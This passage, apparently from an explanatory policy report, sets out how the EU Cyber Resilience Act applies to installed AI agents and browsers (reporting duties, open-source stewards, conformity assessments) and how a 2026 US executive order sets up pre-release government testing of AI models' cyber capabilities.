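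Whether an AI tool falls under the Act depends mainly on where it runs. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises guidance the Commission adopted on 27 July. The Act applies to software that people download or install, so it should cover a coding agent on a developer's computer or an AI browser. It usually doesn't cover a chatbot available only through a website. If an installed product needs its maker's servers for one of its functions, those servers count as part of the product.

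The reporting duty fits some of the earlier attacks better than others. Under the legal text on EUR-Lex, an incident affecting a product's security is severe if it could lead to malicious code running in the product or on a user's systems. The tampered Amazon Q update would probably have qualified, although its code never worked. Malicious add-ons in a maker's own store may qualify too. Counterfeits, which tend to be the first attacks to arrive, probably would not qualify because they are somebody else's products, so they may go unreported.

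The rules are lighter for free software. A private individual who gives software away is generally outside the Act, so OpenClaw would probably have been exempt while Steinberger ran it alone. Some organisations that support open-source projects count as "stewards". ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) says that stewards must report to the extent that they help develop a product. But ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page, which mentions an upgrade on 4 November, includes them only "once applicable", so their duty had apparently not begun when the page was written.

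Reporting comes after an attack and does not slow a release. The rules that could slow one apply from 11 December 2027, when manufacturers must assess a product's risks and build in suitable security before selling it. According to Orrick, the guidance doesn't let them base the standard on their own commercial strategy or costs. If they can't reduce a risk enough, they may have to change the product's design or remove a function. The guidance isn't binding, but for products within scope it leaves manufacturers little room to follow Grigg's advice to wait.

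These later rules depend on the product's version and take little account of growth in its use. Further downloads of the same version don't count as placing a new product on the market, so a tool can go from 1,000 users to ten million without a new conformity assessment, although its maker must keep the risk assessment up to date. An update that adds a risky function may require a new conformity assessment if it changes the product's purpose or significantly alters its risks. A maker that plans to release some functions later could probably avoid some repeated work by assessing them from the start.

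### Early government access in the United States

The American rules concern a different danger, the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models themselves. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, set up classified tests of these capabilities. Developers of the most capable models can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". News reports often describe this as 30 days before public release, but under the order's wording the public could wait longer if the partners get access first.

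The tests mainly concern what an attacker could do with a model, such as find flaws in other people's software. They are not designed to measure how easily someone could deceive the model and rob its user. The process would not cover a model with modest hacking skills, even if it powered an agent with millions of users and an unchecked add-on store. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the review framework also excludes open models. The 30 days could still help users if the developer spends them preparing protections, but the order does not require this.

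The order calls the framework voluntary and says it creates no licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to remove two Anthropic models from public access, and two weeks after that, GPT-5.6 had a limited release. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, therefore calls the system licensing in practice.

The White House says it finalised the framework on 1 August but has not published it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit that the campaign group Protect Democracy filed on 1 September to obtain it. Six weeks later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was still unclear which models the framework covered. A company outside the White House's meetings may therefore not know whether a review will delay its launch.
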